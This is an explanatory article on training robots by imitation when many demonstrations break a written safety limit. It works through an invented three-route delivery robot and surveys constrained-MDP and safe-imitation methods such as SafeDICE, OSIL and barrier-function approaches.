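# Enforcing Stated Safety Constraints When Demonstrations Take Risky Routes

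## A goal to copy, a rule to keep, and demonstrations that break the rule

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, teaches a machine a task by showing it examples. A person, or sometimes another controller, performs the task while sensors record the situations the performer faced and the actions taken. A learning algorithm then fits a model to the recordings. Engineers use the method for robot arms, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, mostly because demonstrating a task is easier than specifying it. For example, almost anyone can show a robot how to wipe a countertop, but few people could define a numerical score for how well it was wiped.

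However, recordings of skilled people also include the risks they took. Drivers who get across town smoothly often break traffic rules. Suppose someone entitled to set the rules has written down a safety requirement that many of the recorded runs break. The engineer then wants a machine that achieves the demonstrators' goal by different means.

### An invented delivery robot

In an invented example, a robot carries parcels from a depot to a door and can take any of three routes. Its operator requires that the risk of collision on a trip not exceed 0.5%. To train the robot, people steered it by remote control on 100 trips.

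| Route | Time | Collision risk per trip | Demonstrations | Within the 0.5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 s | 2% | 70 | No |
| Middle | 14 s | 0.4% | 20 | Yes |
| Long | 20 s | 0.1% | 10 | Yes |

The 0.5% limit is a stated constraint: a safety requirement that someone entitled to set it wrote down, independently of the demonstrations. A demonstration is compliant if it keeps the constraint and violating if it breaks it, whether or not an accident followed. A run along the short route is therefore a violating demonstration even if the robot arrives without a collision. Accidents are rare even among risky runs, so searching the recordings for crashes can miss the violations. With these numbers, there is roughly a 22% chance that all 100 trips end without a collision, and an engineer who found no crashes could wrongly conclude that every demonstration was compliant.

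If the robot imitates its demonstrators perfectly, taking each route as often as they did, its collision rate is 0.70 × 2% + 0.20 × 0.4% + 0.10 × 0.1% = 1.49%, three times the limit. The short route accounts for 1.40 points of that. More accurate imitation would not lower the rate, because the imitation is already perfect. A common simplification, always taking the most frequent action in the data, would raise the rate to 2%, because the robot would use the short route every time.

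### Why the means come along with the goal

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the learner observes (its state) to what it does (its action). The simplest way to train one is behaviour cloning, which turns the recordings into a long list of questions with known answers: in this situation, what did the demonstrator do? The policy gives a probability to each possible action, and training raises the probability of the recorded ones. In the formulation that *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes, cloning minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions,

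$$\min_\pi \; -\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where each pair $(s_i, a_i)$ is a recorded state and the action the demonstrator took there. At the point where the robot's three routes part, the sum is −(70 log p_short + 20 log p_middle + 10 log p_long), and it is smallest when the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Neither seconds nor collisions appear anywhere in the expression. The trained policy reaches the door because the demonstrators reached the door, and it takes the short route for exactly the same reason.

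Current robot models mostly learn this way, at a much larger scale. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) discusses vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a verbal instruction and output movements. It points out that imitation reproduces only the demonstrated behaviour and does not explicitly enforce safety when the robot runs. A newer design supplies demonstrations when the robot is used, without retraining. *JEDI* (2026) notes that a policy that follows the demonstrations it receives will also follow wrong or harmful ones. It proposes controlling who can add demonstrations and keeping safety limits that do not depend on them.

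Real policies also make mistakes, which may add risk on top of the 1.49%. Each action changes the next situation, so a slightly misaligned grasp can bring a robot somewhere that no demonstration covers, where its next action is even less reliable. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) traces concern about these compounding errors to the late 1980s and notes that recent theory has identified settings in which guarantees need not weaken as the task gets longer. But even eliminating compounding errors would leave the delivery robot's risk at 1.49%.

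Occupancy matching asks for more than agreement action by action: the learner must visit the same situations as the demonstrator, about as often. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, work with the occupancy measure of a policy,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

which measures how often the policy is in state s and takes action a. The discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, gives later steps less weight. In their method a second network learns to distinguish the learner's state–action pairs from the demonstrator's, and the policy trains to produce pairs that this network cannot tell apart from the demonstrator's.

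The occupancy measure also explains why the learner copies the demonstrator's risks. For any quantity c defined on state–action pairs, the expected discounted total is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ over all pairs. If the learner's occupancy equals the demonstrator's, the totals agree for every such quantity. This includes progress towards the door and an indicator that is 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise, so the learner makes as much progress as the demonstrator and collides as often. Exact matching therefore cannot preserve the progress and remove the collisions. In practice the matching is only approximate (Ho and Ermon note that exact matching to a finite sample would prevent the learner from visiting any state–action pair absent from the sample), but there is no general reason to expect the error to make the learner safer.

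Inverse reinforcement learning infers a score that reflects what the demonstrators wanted and then optimises it, but that score includes their attitude to danger. Someone who picks the short route over the middle one saves 4 seconds and accepts an extra 1.6 percentage points of collision risk. If that person trades time against risk consistently, they treat a collision as no worse than 250 seconds of delay (4 divided by 0.016). A robot that optimises the inferred score will weigh collisions against delay in the same way.

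Measurements on household tasks support this. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that tracks damage to objects, and designed most of its tasks so that an easy method risks damage while a more careful one does not. In a countertop-wiping task, a policy trained on all their human demonstrations finished every run, but only 35% of runs safely. They also ran policies trained on demonstrations from people who had no damage display on a real arm, for two tasks with ten trials each. The arm completed 70% of the trials, completed 5% safely and behaved unsafely in 75%. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the gap between completing a task and completing it safely is very large.

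More data of the same kind may not close this gap. *SafeManip* (2026) compares three training regimes for one robot model, GR00T N1.5. Task success rose from 17.8% under the weakest regime to 54.7% under the strongest, while the number of violations per occasion when a safety rule applied stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The kinds of violations did change, as the more capable versions dropped things less often and broke containment rules more often.

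### A goal within a limit

The standard way to write down "pursue the goal, but stay within a limit" is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward at each step. The CMDP adds a cost c at each step and a limit d on its expected total:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

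*Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Varakantham and Cheng, 2024) uses essentially this formulation. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) allows several costs, each with its own limit. Some of the imitation literature, including Ho and Ermon, uses "cost" for whatever the demonstrator is minimising, but here it always means danger. For the delivery robot, the reward is minus the number of seconds, the cost is 1 if the robot collides, γ is 1 and d is 0.005. When the reward is unknown, as it usually is in imitation, closeness to the demonstrators' occupancy can replace it, with the constraint unchanged.

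Subtracting a penalty for collisions from the reward may not be an adequate substitute for a limit. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) object that an autonomous vehicle "absolutely must avoid collision", whereas a penalty only discourages it. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some CMDPs, every reward function that inverse reinforcement learning could return has an unsafe optimal policy.

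The delivery robot shows how this can happen. If the 0.5% collision limit is an average over many trips, the fastest way to meet it is to take the short route on one trip in sixteen and the middle route on the others, for an average time of 13.75 seconds. A penalised score makes this mixture optimal only if the short and middle routes score equally, which happens when the penalty for a collision is 250 seconds. But with that penalty, a robot that always takes the short route scores just as well, even though it collides four times as often as the limit allows. The constraint therefore determines how often the robot should take each route, which the penalised score leaves open.

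### What form the rule can take

"0.5%" could mean an average over many trips or something else, and the choice affects what the robot may do. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven common formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. These differ in whether they limit a running total or every step, and in whether the limit must hold in expectation or with certainty.

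The average constraint, which limits the expected total cost, is among the most popular. It fits the mathematics of reward, and most of the ready-made software that Wachi and colleagues list supports it. Its weakness is that safe trips can offset dangerous ones, which is how it allowed the short route on one trip in sixteen. Other formulations limit the worst outcomes directly, for instance through conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

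Most people have in mind something closer to a limit on probability, where the chance that the robot ever enters an unsafe state during a run must stay below some δ. Wachi and colleagues call this form quite challenging to solve directly, so researchers usually replace it with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a run whose steps are numbered from 0 to T. It assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, and requires the expected total cost to be zero or less. The δ/(T+1) terms add up to δ over the run, so the expected number of unsafe steps can be at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number, so it is also at most δ.

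A robot can meet the limit on the probability of straying and still exceed the limit on expected unsafe steps. If it strays into a forbidden area on one trip in 400 and spends ten steps there each time, its probability of straying is 0.25%, within a 0.5% limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.025, five times the limit. Limiting the expected number instead of the probability is therefore safe but sometimes needlessly strict. Discounting loosens this limit slightly: with γ below 1, the probability can exceed δ by an amount that vanishes as γ approaches 1. If a collision ends the delivery robot's trip, these differences don't matter, because there is at most one collision per trip and the expected number equals the probability.

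A hard constraint applies to every step or every run, with no averaging. It can restrict actions, as a speed limit does, or states. Huang and colleagues express collision avoidance as h(x) ≥ 0 at all times, where x is the robot's physical state and h can encode its distance from the nearest obstacle. Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints that must hold with certainty usually increase safety and reduce reward. Such constraints can also be impossible to meet. A hard ban on collisions would rule out all three of the delivery robot's routes, since even the long one carries a 0.1% risk. The robot could comply only by staying in the depot. It can, however, follow a hard rule never to take a route whose risk exceeds 0.5%. The operator means the limit this way, so each run in the table counts as compliant or violating by itself. Under an average constraint, only the whole set of runs could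 break the rule.

Some rules specify the order of events. For example, a robot must stop before it crosses, or clear what rests on a box before it pulls the box out. A single snapshot cannot show whether the robot kept such a rule, so the checker has to look at the whole run or keep a record of what has already happened. Engineers often write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that also returns a margin, so a contact of 201 newtons counts as a slight breach of a 200-newton limit and one of 500 newtons as a severe breach.

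Violations of rules about order are easy to miss if one checks only the outcome. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four robot policies, which often reached the goal without first dealing with whatever supported, covered or contained the object, or left things unstable afterwards. About 71% of the successful runs broke the task's safety requirement, and adding a general safety reminder to the instructions lowered this to 70%.

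### The signal and the limit

A numerical constraint has a cost signal, which is the measured quantity that counts as danger, and a cost limit, which is the maximum allowed. Fan and colleagues use contact force as one signal and limit it to 200 newtons, a figure they took from a technical specification for robots that work beside people. Balaji and colleagues use a health score for each object, which starts at 100 and falls with damage, and they count a run as safe if every score stays above 95.

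A signal can be inaccurate. Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator smooths out brief, hard impacts, so a policy that meets a force limit on smoothed readings may exceed it on a real table. Some signals are also much harder to obtain. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes explicit constraints, which a computer can evaluate with a formula, from implicit ones, where the system is too complex for an accurate formula and engineers must learn a checking function instead. The robot's speed would be explicit, but its collision risk on a given route would almost certainly be implicit, and the percentages in the table don't show the work of estimating them. The limit, by contrast, is a decision, so better sensors would improve the operator's estimate of the middle route's risk but would not settle whether 0.4% is acceptable.

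Shao and colleagues assume that sensors provide the signal, such as an electric vehicle's battery level and temperature, but that nobody has provided the limit. They therefore require the learner's expected cost to be no higher than the demonstrators', which is sensible if the demonstrators were respecting an unspoken limit. For the delivery robot, this requirement would set the limit at 1.49%, and the imitator that collides three times as often as allowed would pass. Shao and colleagues contrast their problem with an earlier one from Cheng and colleagues (2023), in which the signal and the limit are both given and only the reward is missing. The delivery robot's problem is of the earlier kind, with the added difficulty that its demonstrators exceeded the limit.

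### Needless and unavoidable violations

A violation is needless if a compliant way to the same goal was available, and unavoidable if there was none. All 70 runs along the short route are needless violations, because the middle route reaches the same door within the limit and takes four seconds longer. If building work closed the middle and long routes, every delivery would carry a 2% risk. No training method could then find a compliant delivery, and the operator would have to give up either the limit or the deliveries.

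Whether the violations count as needless depends on how one describes the goal. If a parcel had to arrive within 12 seconds, only the short route would be fast enough, and the violations in the same 70 runs would be unavoidable. Calling them needless therefore means claiming that saving four seconds was not essential to the demonstrators' goal. That claim is plausible for parcels but would need an argument for an ambulance.

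Evidence suggests that many violations by learned policies are needless. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) compared ordinary imitation with constrained imitation on a simulated racing task. The constraints cut the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1% without changing the lap time, so nearly all of those violations did not make the car faster. In *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a collision guard even raised the success rate of robots that follow spoken directions through buildings, by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. Part of that gain arises because an action that would cause a collision in this test leaves the robot stuck in place. The same work found that there was rarely a safe action close to the one the robot preferred. Avoiding a needless violation may therefore require a different route, as it does for the delivery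 robot, where a small steering correction would not turn the short route into the middle one.

It is harder to show that a violation is unavoidable. For each of 58 tasks, Fan and colleagues recorded the lowest rate of unsafe successes among the policies they tested. The rate was above zero on 26 tasks and at least 20% on 15. On one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every success by every policy broke a rule. They do not call these violations unavoidable. The task may require the contact, or the rule may fit the task badly, and they had already switched off their tilt limit for tasks such as putting a bottle in a wine rack. Policies trained on similar demonstrations may also have learned the same unsafe behavior. A compliant run, by a person or a planning program, would show that the violations were avoidable. Repeated failure to find one is only weak evidence that they were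 unavoidable.

For the delivery robot, the compliant route is known. The engineer has to produce a policy that delivers the parcels, resembles the demonstrators wherever their driving was acceptable, and stays within the 0.5% limit. This doesn't require knowing why people chose the short route. Whether those 70 runs are evidence about the limit itself is a separate question. The demonstrators may have known that a collision at that speed only scuffs the paint, which the operator might want to know, or they may have been paid by the trip.

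The recordings alone cannot show which of these explanations is right. The usual methods for inferring rules from behaviour do not help, because they assume the demonstrators obeyed the rules. Lindner and colleagues and Chou and colleagues both start from safe demonstrations. Chou and colleagues reason that if a good demonstrator passed up a better path, some unknown constraint must forbid it. If paths are ranked by travel time, the delivery robot's best path is the one that 70 of the 100 runs took, so the same reasoning would conclude that this path is permitted, even though the operator's written limit forbids it.

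## Sorting the demonstrations before learning from them

If the operator has put the limit in writing, an engineer does not have to infer it from the recordings. The engineer still has to sort them, because the learner should treat runs that break the limit differently from runs that keep it.

### Checking each run

A written rule usually has to be made more precise before a computer can check it. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) translated German rules for dual carriageways into logical formulas and tested them on recorded traffic. The regulations left gaps, mainly in the predicates, the yes-or-no statements that a formula combines, such as whether a car is keeping a safe distance. The tests helped settle these definitions and showed that human drivers break the formal rules to varying extents. The work did not determine how many flagged violations were false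 alarms or how many real ones the formulas missed, and an engineer has to answer both questions for any checker.

The check for the delivery robot has four steps:

1. Write the rule as a condition on something the sensors recorded. Here, the robot must take no route whose collision risk exceeds 0.5%.
2. Match each run's recorded positions to a route. A run that changes route halfway, or fits none of the three, goes to a person.
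3. Look up the risk of that route. The estimate has to come from outside the 100 runs, for instance from simulation or a much longer history of trips.
4. Store the verdict with the run, along with the size of the breach and the moments when it began and ended.

The details in step 4 are useful later because a slight breach may deserve different treatment from a severe one. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2021), Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis use temporal-logic rules to evaluate and rank demonstrations, so the learner does not have to treat them all as equally good.

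### Why accident records are not enough

It is tempting to skip the checker and flag the runs that ended in a collision. The 22% chance that none of the 100 demonstrations did comes from multiplying the chances of a clean trip:

$$0.98^{70} \times 0.996^{20} \times 0.999^{10} \approx 0.243 \times 0.923 \times 0.990 \approx 0.22.$$

The expected number of collisions is 1.49, and an engineer who got one or two would flag only those runs, leaving at least 68 violating runs in the data. Flagging runs by collision can also pick out the wrong run, because about 5% of collisions happen on the compliant middle route.

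A clean record can't easily show that a route is safe, either. If a route has a 0.5% risk, the chance of 600 trips without a collision is just under 5%, so an engineer who relied on clean trips alone would need about 600 to be reasonably confident that the risk is below the limit. The middle route is below the limit, but it would have only a 9% chance of completing 600 trips without a collision. Even if all 20 recorded trips along it were clean, they could not rule out a risk as high as 13%.

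The checker therefore needs a quantity it can measure on every run, such as speed or distance to the nearest obstacle. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) had a mobile robot drive past two obstacles to a goal, and measured the fraction of time it spent too close to an obstacle. Two of the policies they compared each reached the goal without a collision in eight out of ten trials, but one was too close 0.7% of the time and the other 4.9%.

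### Testing whether a violation was needless

To find out whether a violation was needless, the engineer looks for a compliant plan that reaches the same goal and compares the time and other resources the two plans use. The easiest place to look is the data, which for the delivery robot include the 20 runs along the middle route. If the data contain no compliant run, a planning program can search for one with the rule as a hard requirement, or a person can try the task again with instructions to follow the rule. A plan found by a program still needs a real trial, since the program's model may leave out whatever made the demonstrator avoid that route.

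The comparison gives a price for compliance, here four seconds per trip, and the operator decides whether the goal allows for it.

The search has to start from the situation the demonstrator faced. If a lorry had blocked the other two routes on five of the 70 trips, those five violations would have been unavoidable and the other 65 still needless. The five runs need separate handling because in that situation the robot may have to wait or call someone.

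Kwon, Lee and colleagues give a clear example of needless violations in *Safe CoR*. They trained one agent in a driving simulator under a loose safety limit so that it would prioritize performance. It averaged 25.6 crashes and road departures per episode and earned a reward of 862. A human driver in the same simulator earned a higher reward, 924, with no violations.

### Dropping or down-weighting the violating runs

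The simplest option is to delete the 70 violating runs. A perfect clone of the remaining 30 takes the middle route on two trips in three and the long route on the others. Its collision rate is 0.30%, and every trip complies. But the average trip takes 16 seconds, two more than if the robot always took the middle route, because the ten most cautious runs keep their full weight in training.

Learning only from the safe demonstrations can hurt performance much more on a real machine. Seo and colleagues recorded 114 joystick-driven runs, of which the operator drove ten fast and ten conservatively. A policy cloned from the ten conservative runs took 36 seconds to reach the goal, while a method that also used the fast runs took 17. The cloned policy was not especially safe either, failing two of ten trials and spending 3.8% of the time too close to an obstacle. With so few runs to learn from, it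 probably drifted into positions the operator had never been in.

Deleting unsafe demonstrations can also leave very little data. Seo and colleagues sorted the runs in a collection of simulated tasks by performance and safety. In one task, where a small robot circles inside boundaries, only 3% of the 793 high-performing runs were safe.

What worries me most about deletion in the general case is not the number of runs but which ones disappear.

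Demonstrators tend to break rules when the situation is hard, so deleting violations can delete every example of a hard situation. Suppose a van stood in the yard on 12 of the 100 trips and the demonstrators took the short route on all 12. Deleting those runs leaves no recording of the van, and the robot first meets it on a real delivery. The engineer can't detect this gap from the total of 30 remaining runs, and has to count the kept and deleted runs for each kind of situation, then collect new compliant demonstrations wherever none remain.

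All three routes share the exit from the depot and the handover at the door, so the engineer can avoid some of the loss by cutting out only the part of each run that breaks the rule. Behaviour cloning can use the remaining pieces because it learns from single steps.

Reweighting keeps the violating runs but counts them for less. Each recorded step gets a weight $w_i$ in the cloning objective:

$$\min_\pi \; -\sum_i w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

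If compliant runs have weight 1 and runs along the short route have weight w, the trained robot takes the short route on 70w/(70w + 30) of its trips. To bring the average collision rate down to 0.5%, w has to fall to about 0.057, and the robot still takes the short route on 12% of trips. That would satisfy an average constraint, but the operator's limit applies to each trip, so only a weight of zero satisfies it. Reweighting makes more sense when breaches vary in size and the slight ones are tolerable, or when the violating runs contain useful behaviour that the engineer cannot easily cut out.

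### Keeping the goal or correcting the actions

A run that violates the constraint can still show the goal. All 70 runs along the short route end with a parcel at the right door. The engineer can keep that end state as the goal, discard the path, and let a planner or a trial-and-error learner find a compliant route. This removes all of the demonstrators' risky choices, but also everything else they knew about the journey, such as how to take a kerb without tipping the parcel. It also requires a model of the surroundings or a safe place to practise. The method works badly when the way a task is done is part of the goal. For example, a photograph of a clean countertop does not show how hard to press when wiping it.

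Another option is to repair the run. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, let a demonstrator add a rule in temporal logic after giving the demonstration. Their system turns the rule into a loss, a number that training can reduce step by step, and adds it to a loss for departing from the original motion. The learned motion satisfies the rule and stays close to the demonstration. They ran the system on a PR-2, a two-armed research robot, where a demonstrator started from an imperfect motion and improved it by adding rules.

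Repair keeps the hard situations that deletion would lose, and it works well when a small change can fix the breach, such as when an arm passes too near a glass. It works poorly for the delivery robot, because no small change turns the short route into the middle one. A repaired action also leads somewhere the demonstrator did not go, where the rest of the recording may no longer fit. A related technique works during training and moves each action the learner proposes to the nearest safe one.

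### Learning from a few labelled violations

The methods so far need to know whether each run breaks the rule. This is easy if a program can check, but slow if a person has to watch every recording. Several methods therefore use a small set of runs labelled as violations and a large unlabelled set. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) and the later *SafeMIL* (2025) both do this.

SafeDICE works by subtraction. Write $d_U$ for the occupancy measure of the unlabelled data, scaled to add up to 1. Write $d_N$ for the occupancy of the violating behaviour and $d_P$ for that of the compliant behaviour. If a fraction α of the unlabelled data is violating, then

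$$d_U = (1-\alpha)\,d_P + \alpha\,d_N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_P = \frac{d_U - \alpha\,d_N}{1-\alpha}.$$

Where the delivery robot's routes split, $d_U$ is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the short, middle and long routes, and $d_N$ is 1, 0 and 0. With α = 0.7, subtracting $\alpha d_N$ from $d_U$ leaves 0, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing by 0.3 gives a policy that takes the middle route on two trips in three and the long route on one in three. Deletion gives the same policy, but here a person had to label only a handful of runs along the short route.

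Nobody knows α in advance. However, α cannot be larger than the smallest value of $d_U/d_N$, or the subtraction would produce a negative frequency somewhere. SafeDICE sets α to that smallest value, which is 0.7/1 = 0.7 for the delivery robot. The choice is exactly right if violators do something that compliant demonstrators never do. If compliant demonstrators also do it, but only a fraction ε as often, the estimate of $d_P$ is off by at most ε in total variation, the largest error in the probability of any set of situations and actions. (Jang and colleagues give a slightly smaller bound, ε/(1+ε), but their proof contains a sign error.)

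The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell the labelled violations from the unlabelled data. Its output gives an estimate of $d_N/d_U$ for each situation and action.
2. Set α from the smallest value of the inverse ratio.
3. Compute a weight for each unlabelled step, so that the weighted data match $d_P$ as closely as any real policy could. A real policy can only act in situations that its earlier actions lead to.
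4. Clone the unlabelled data with those weights.

Step 2 is fragile because the smallest of many noisy estimates tends to be too small. If the classifier's errors gave α = 0.5 for the delivery robot, the short route would still make up 40% of trips after the subtraction, and the collision rate would be 0.98%, nearly twice the limit.

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated tasks. In each, the unlabelled data came from two trained agents, one that stayed within the safety limit and one that broke it. The table compares SafeDICE with plain cloning of the unlabelled data. Return is the score on the task itself.

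| Task | Labelled violations | Unlabelled runs | Violating episodes, cloning | Violating episodes, SafeDICE | Return, cloning | Return, SafeDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 10 | 2,000 | 22% | 0% | 98 | 100 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 2,000 | 38% | 24% | 100 | 100 |
| Cartpole | 80 | 5,000 | 48% | 34% | 100 | 100 |
| Goal | 50 | 2,000 | 38% | 21% | 94 | 92 |
| Button | 50 | 2,000 | 49% | 30% | 89 | 71 |

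SafeDICE reduced violations on every task but eliminated them only on Walker. Its lower return on Button is unsurprising because the compliant agent there earned much less than the violating one.

On Cartpole, where a cart must swing up a pole without leaving a permitted zone, most of SafeDICE's remaining violations were avoidable. SafeDICE violated the limit in 34% of episodes, while an algorithm trained on the same data with the true reward and cost labels did so in only 6% and earned a higher return. This comparison, from Jang and colleagues' own appendix, casts doubt on their explanation that the worst episodes went badly because they began in positions from which a violation was unavoidable.

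### When the unlabelled runs vary in safety

SafeDICE treats each unlabelled run as either compliant or violating. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, object that real data rarely divide so neatly. Their motivating example is a large collection of human driving in which all the drivers reach their destinations, but some drive more dangerously than others. They assume a small set of runs that performed well but were very unsafe, and a large set that performed well with mixed safety. Their experiments used simulations rather than human driving, with speed limits in three tasks and obstacles or boundaries in the other three.

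The method first learns a cost signal. A network gives each combination of situation and action a cost between 0 and 1, and the cost C(τ) of a run τ is the discounted sum over its steps. Training takes pairs of runs, one labelled ($\tau_N$) and one from the mixed set ($\tau_U$), and raises the probability

$$p = \frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)} + e^{C(\tau_U)}}$$

that the labelled run is the costlier one. Many of these comparisons are uninformative. If the engineer labelled ten of the delivery robot's short runs, a partner drawn from all 100 would also be a short run 70% of the time. In the other 30% of comparisons, training pushes the cost of the short route up relative to the other two, and that is enough for a ranking. A second training term encourages the network to represent nearby steps of the same run similarly. In tests without this term, the learned policies were less safe.

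The next stage trains a network Q to predict the total future cost of an action. The policy then minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_U}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[Q(s_0, \pi(s_0))\big],$$

where $D_U$ is the mixed set and $s_0$ is a starting situation. The first term is behaviour cloning, which stands in for the unknown reward because the mixed runs all did well. The second penalises predicted danger. The price λ rises when the policy's actions look costlier than the recorded ones, and falls when they look safer.

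Burnwal and colleagues report costs close to those of a policy trained with the true reward and cost labels, and a nearly 2.8-fold advantage over the best competing method. SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning on most of their tasks. This supports their objection to sorting runs into two classes, although they chose data that suit their assumption.

The method has a serious gap for an operator with a numerical limit. Burnwal and colleagues start from a problem that limits the expected cost, but neither the loss above nor the formula for λ includes that limit. The learned cost is also a ranking with no units, so an operator cannot enter a limit such as "0.5%". An engineer with a written rule can at least replace the learned cost with the true one. The appendices to *OSIL* compare the two. The true cost made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks and gave better results on one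 navigation task. On the other two navigation tasks, it gave higher reward, while the learned cost produced a more cautious policy.

### Labelling the fast runs and the safe runs

Seo and colleagues label what the learner may do instead of what it must avoid. They collect one set of runs that are fast but possibly unsafe, and another that are safe but possibly slow. The policy has to match the fast runs as closely as it can while using only combinations of situation and action that occur in the safe runs:

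$$\min_{\pi} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_{\text{fast}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{supp}(d_\pi) \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(d_{\text{safe}}).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, and supp(d), the support of d, is the set of combinations that occur under d. How often the safe demonstrators did something does not matter, so the learner need not copy their slowness.

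This works well for the delivery robot. Suppose the fast set is the 90 runs that took under 15 seconds (70 on the short route and 20 on the middle one) and the safe set is the 30 compliant runs (20 on the middle route and 10 on the long one). Only the middle route is in both sets, so the policy takes it on every trip, in 14 seconds and with a 0.4% risk. That is the best compliant policy available. If the fast set contained only runs along the short route, the two sets would not overlap and the problem would have no solution.

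With Seo and colleagues' method, the real robot reached the goal in all ten trials, took 17 seconds on average, and never came too close to an obstacle. On 38 simulated tasks, with ten fast and ten safe runs per task, the method kept the average cost within the limit on 31. SafeDICE exceeded the limit on 20, which Seo and colleagues attribute to labelled violations that did not cover all the unsafe behaviour. A variant of their method that made the policy resemble the safe runs, rather than only stay within the behaviour they contain, met the limit on 32 tasks but earned a lower return in every group of tasks.

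Cloning only the recorded steps that pass both a "fast" and a "safe" filter met the limit on just 3 of the 38 tasks. The filters were classifiers trained on ten runs each, so the result is stronger evidence against learned filters than against an exact checker like the delivery robot's.

Seo and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions and with high probability, an ideal policy of this kind never enters the unsafe region. The policy they train gives some probability to every action, so the guarantee does not cover it. They also assume that anything in the safe runs is safe wherever it recurs, which can be false for rules about the order of events. For example, if the robot must stop before crossing a junction but the recorded situation leaves out whether it has stopped, crossing looks permitted even without the stop.

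Kwon and colleagues also use two kinds of demonstration, but inside trial-and-error learning with a known reward and cost. They compute a score between 0 and 1 that rises as the robot's situation becomes more like the performance-focused runs and less like the safety-focused ones. The score is added to both the reward and the cost, which makes the learner more careful when it behaves like the performance-focused demonstrator. On a real wheeled robot, this addition cut one standard algorithm's violations from 19.3 per run to none and raised its reward from 8.9 to 16.3. But in the driving simulator, another algorithm's success rate fell from 17% to 2%.

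### Learning a barrier from the demonstrations

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, build the division between safe and unsafe into adversarial imitation, the method of Ho and Ermon in which a second network learns to tell the learner from the demonstrator. They require that network to be a barrier function h, which is positive in safe situations and negative in unsafe ones. It scores a move from situation s to situation s′ as

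$$q(s,s') = h(s') - h(s) + k\,h(s),$$

with k between 0 and 1 in the simplest version. A move is acceptable if q is zero or more, which means that h(s′) is at least (1 − k)h(s). If h were the distance to a wall and k were 0.2, a robot one metre away could come no closer than 80 centimetres in the next step, and no closer than 64 in the step after that. It slows down as it approaches and never reaches the wall.

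Training alternates between updating the barrier network and updating the learner's policy. After the learner tries the task, training adjusts the barrier network so that h is positive in the demonstrator's situations and negative in the learner's. It then updates the policy to score better under the new barrier. The demonstrations only need to record positions, not actions or safety labels.

In a simulated maze with a wall that was absent during training, ordinary adversarial imitation collided in 20.5% of trials, and a version that plans ahead collided in 12.3%. With barrier functions neither collided, although the planning version's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.338. On a real robot, with 20 trials for each method, the two versions without barrier functions collided 10 and 6 times and never reached the goal. The two with barrier functions never collided, but the planning version reached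 the goal 13 times and the other only once, so much of the other's safety came from not reaching the goal. Twenty trials without a collision are weak evidence about rare collisions, for the same reason as the 20 clean trips on the middle route.

The method assumes that everything the demonstrator did is safe and everything the learner does is unsafe. Applied to all 100 delivery runs, it would learn that the short route is safe, so the engineer would have to sort the runs first. Vishwakarma and colleagues point out that unsafe demonstrations could be added directly to the unsafe set, and that a known rule could be added as a second barrier, using the smaller of the two barrier values. They tested neither extension. They also warn that the barrier can become too cautious when the demonstrations cover only a few of the valid ways to do a task, and deleting 70 of the 100 runs would narrow that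 coverage.

### Missing and wrong labels

Small labelling errors matter more when violations outnumber compliant runs. If the delivery robot's checker missed one violating run in ten, seven violating runs would remain alongside the 30 compliant ones. A policy cloned from those 37 runs would take the short route on 19% of trips, and its collision rate would be 0.62%, above the limit. A person can estimate the miss rate by reviewing a random sample of the runs that the checker passed.

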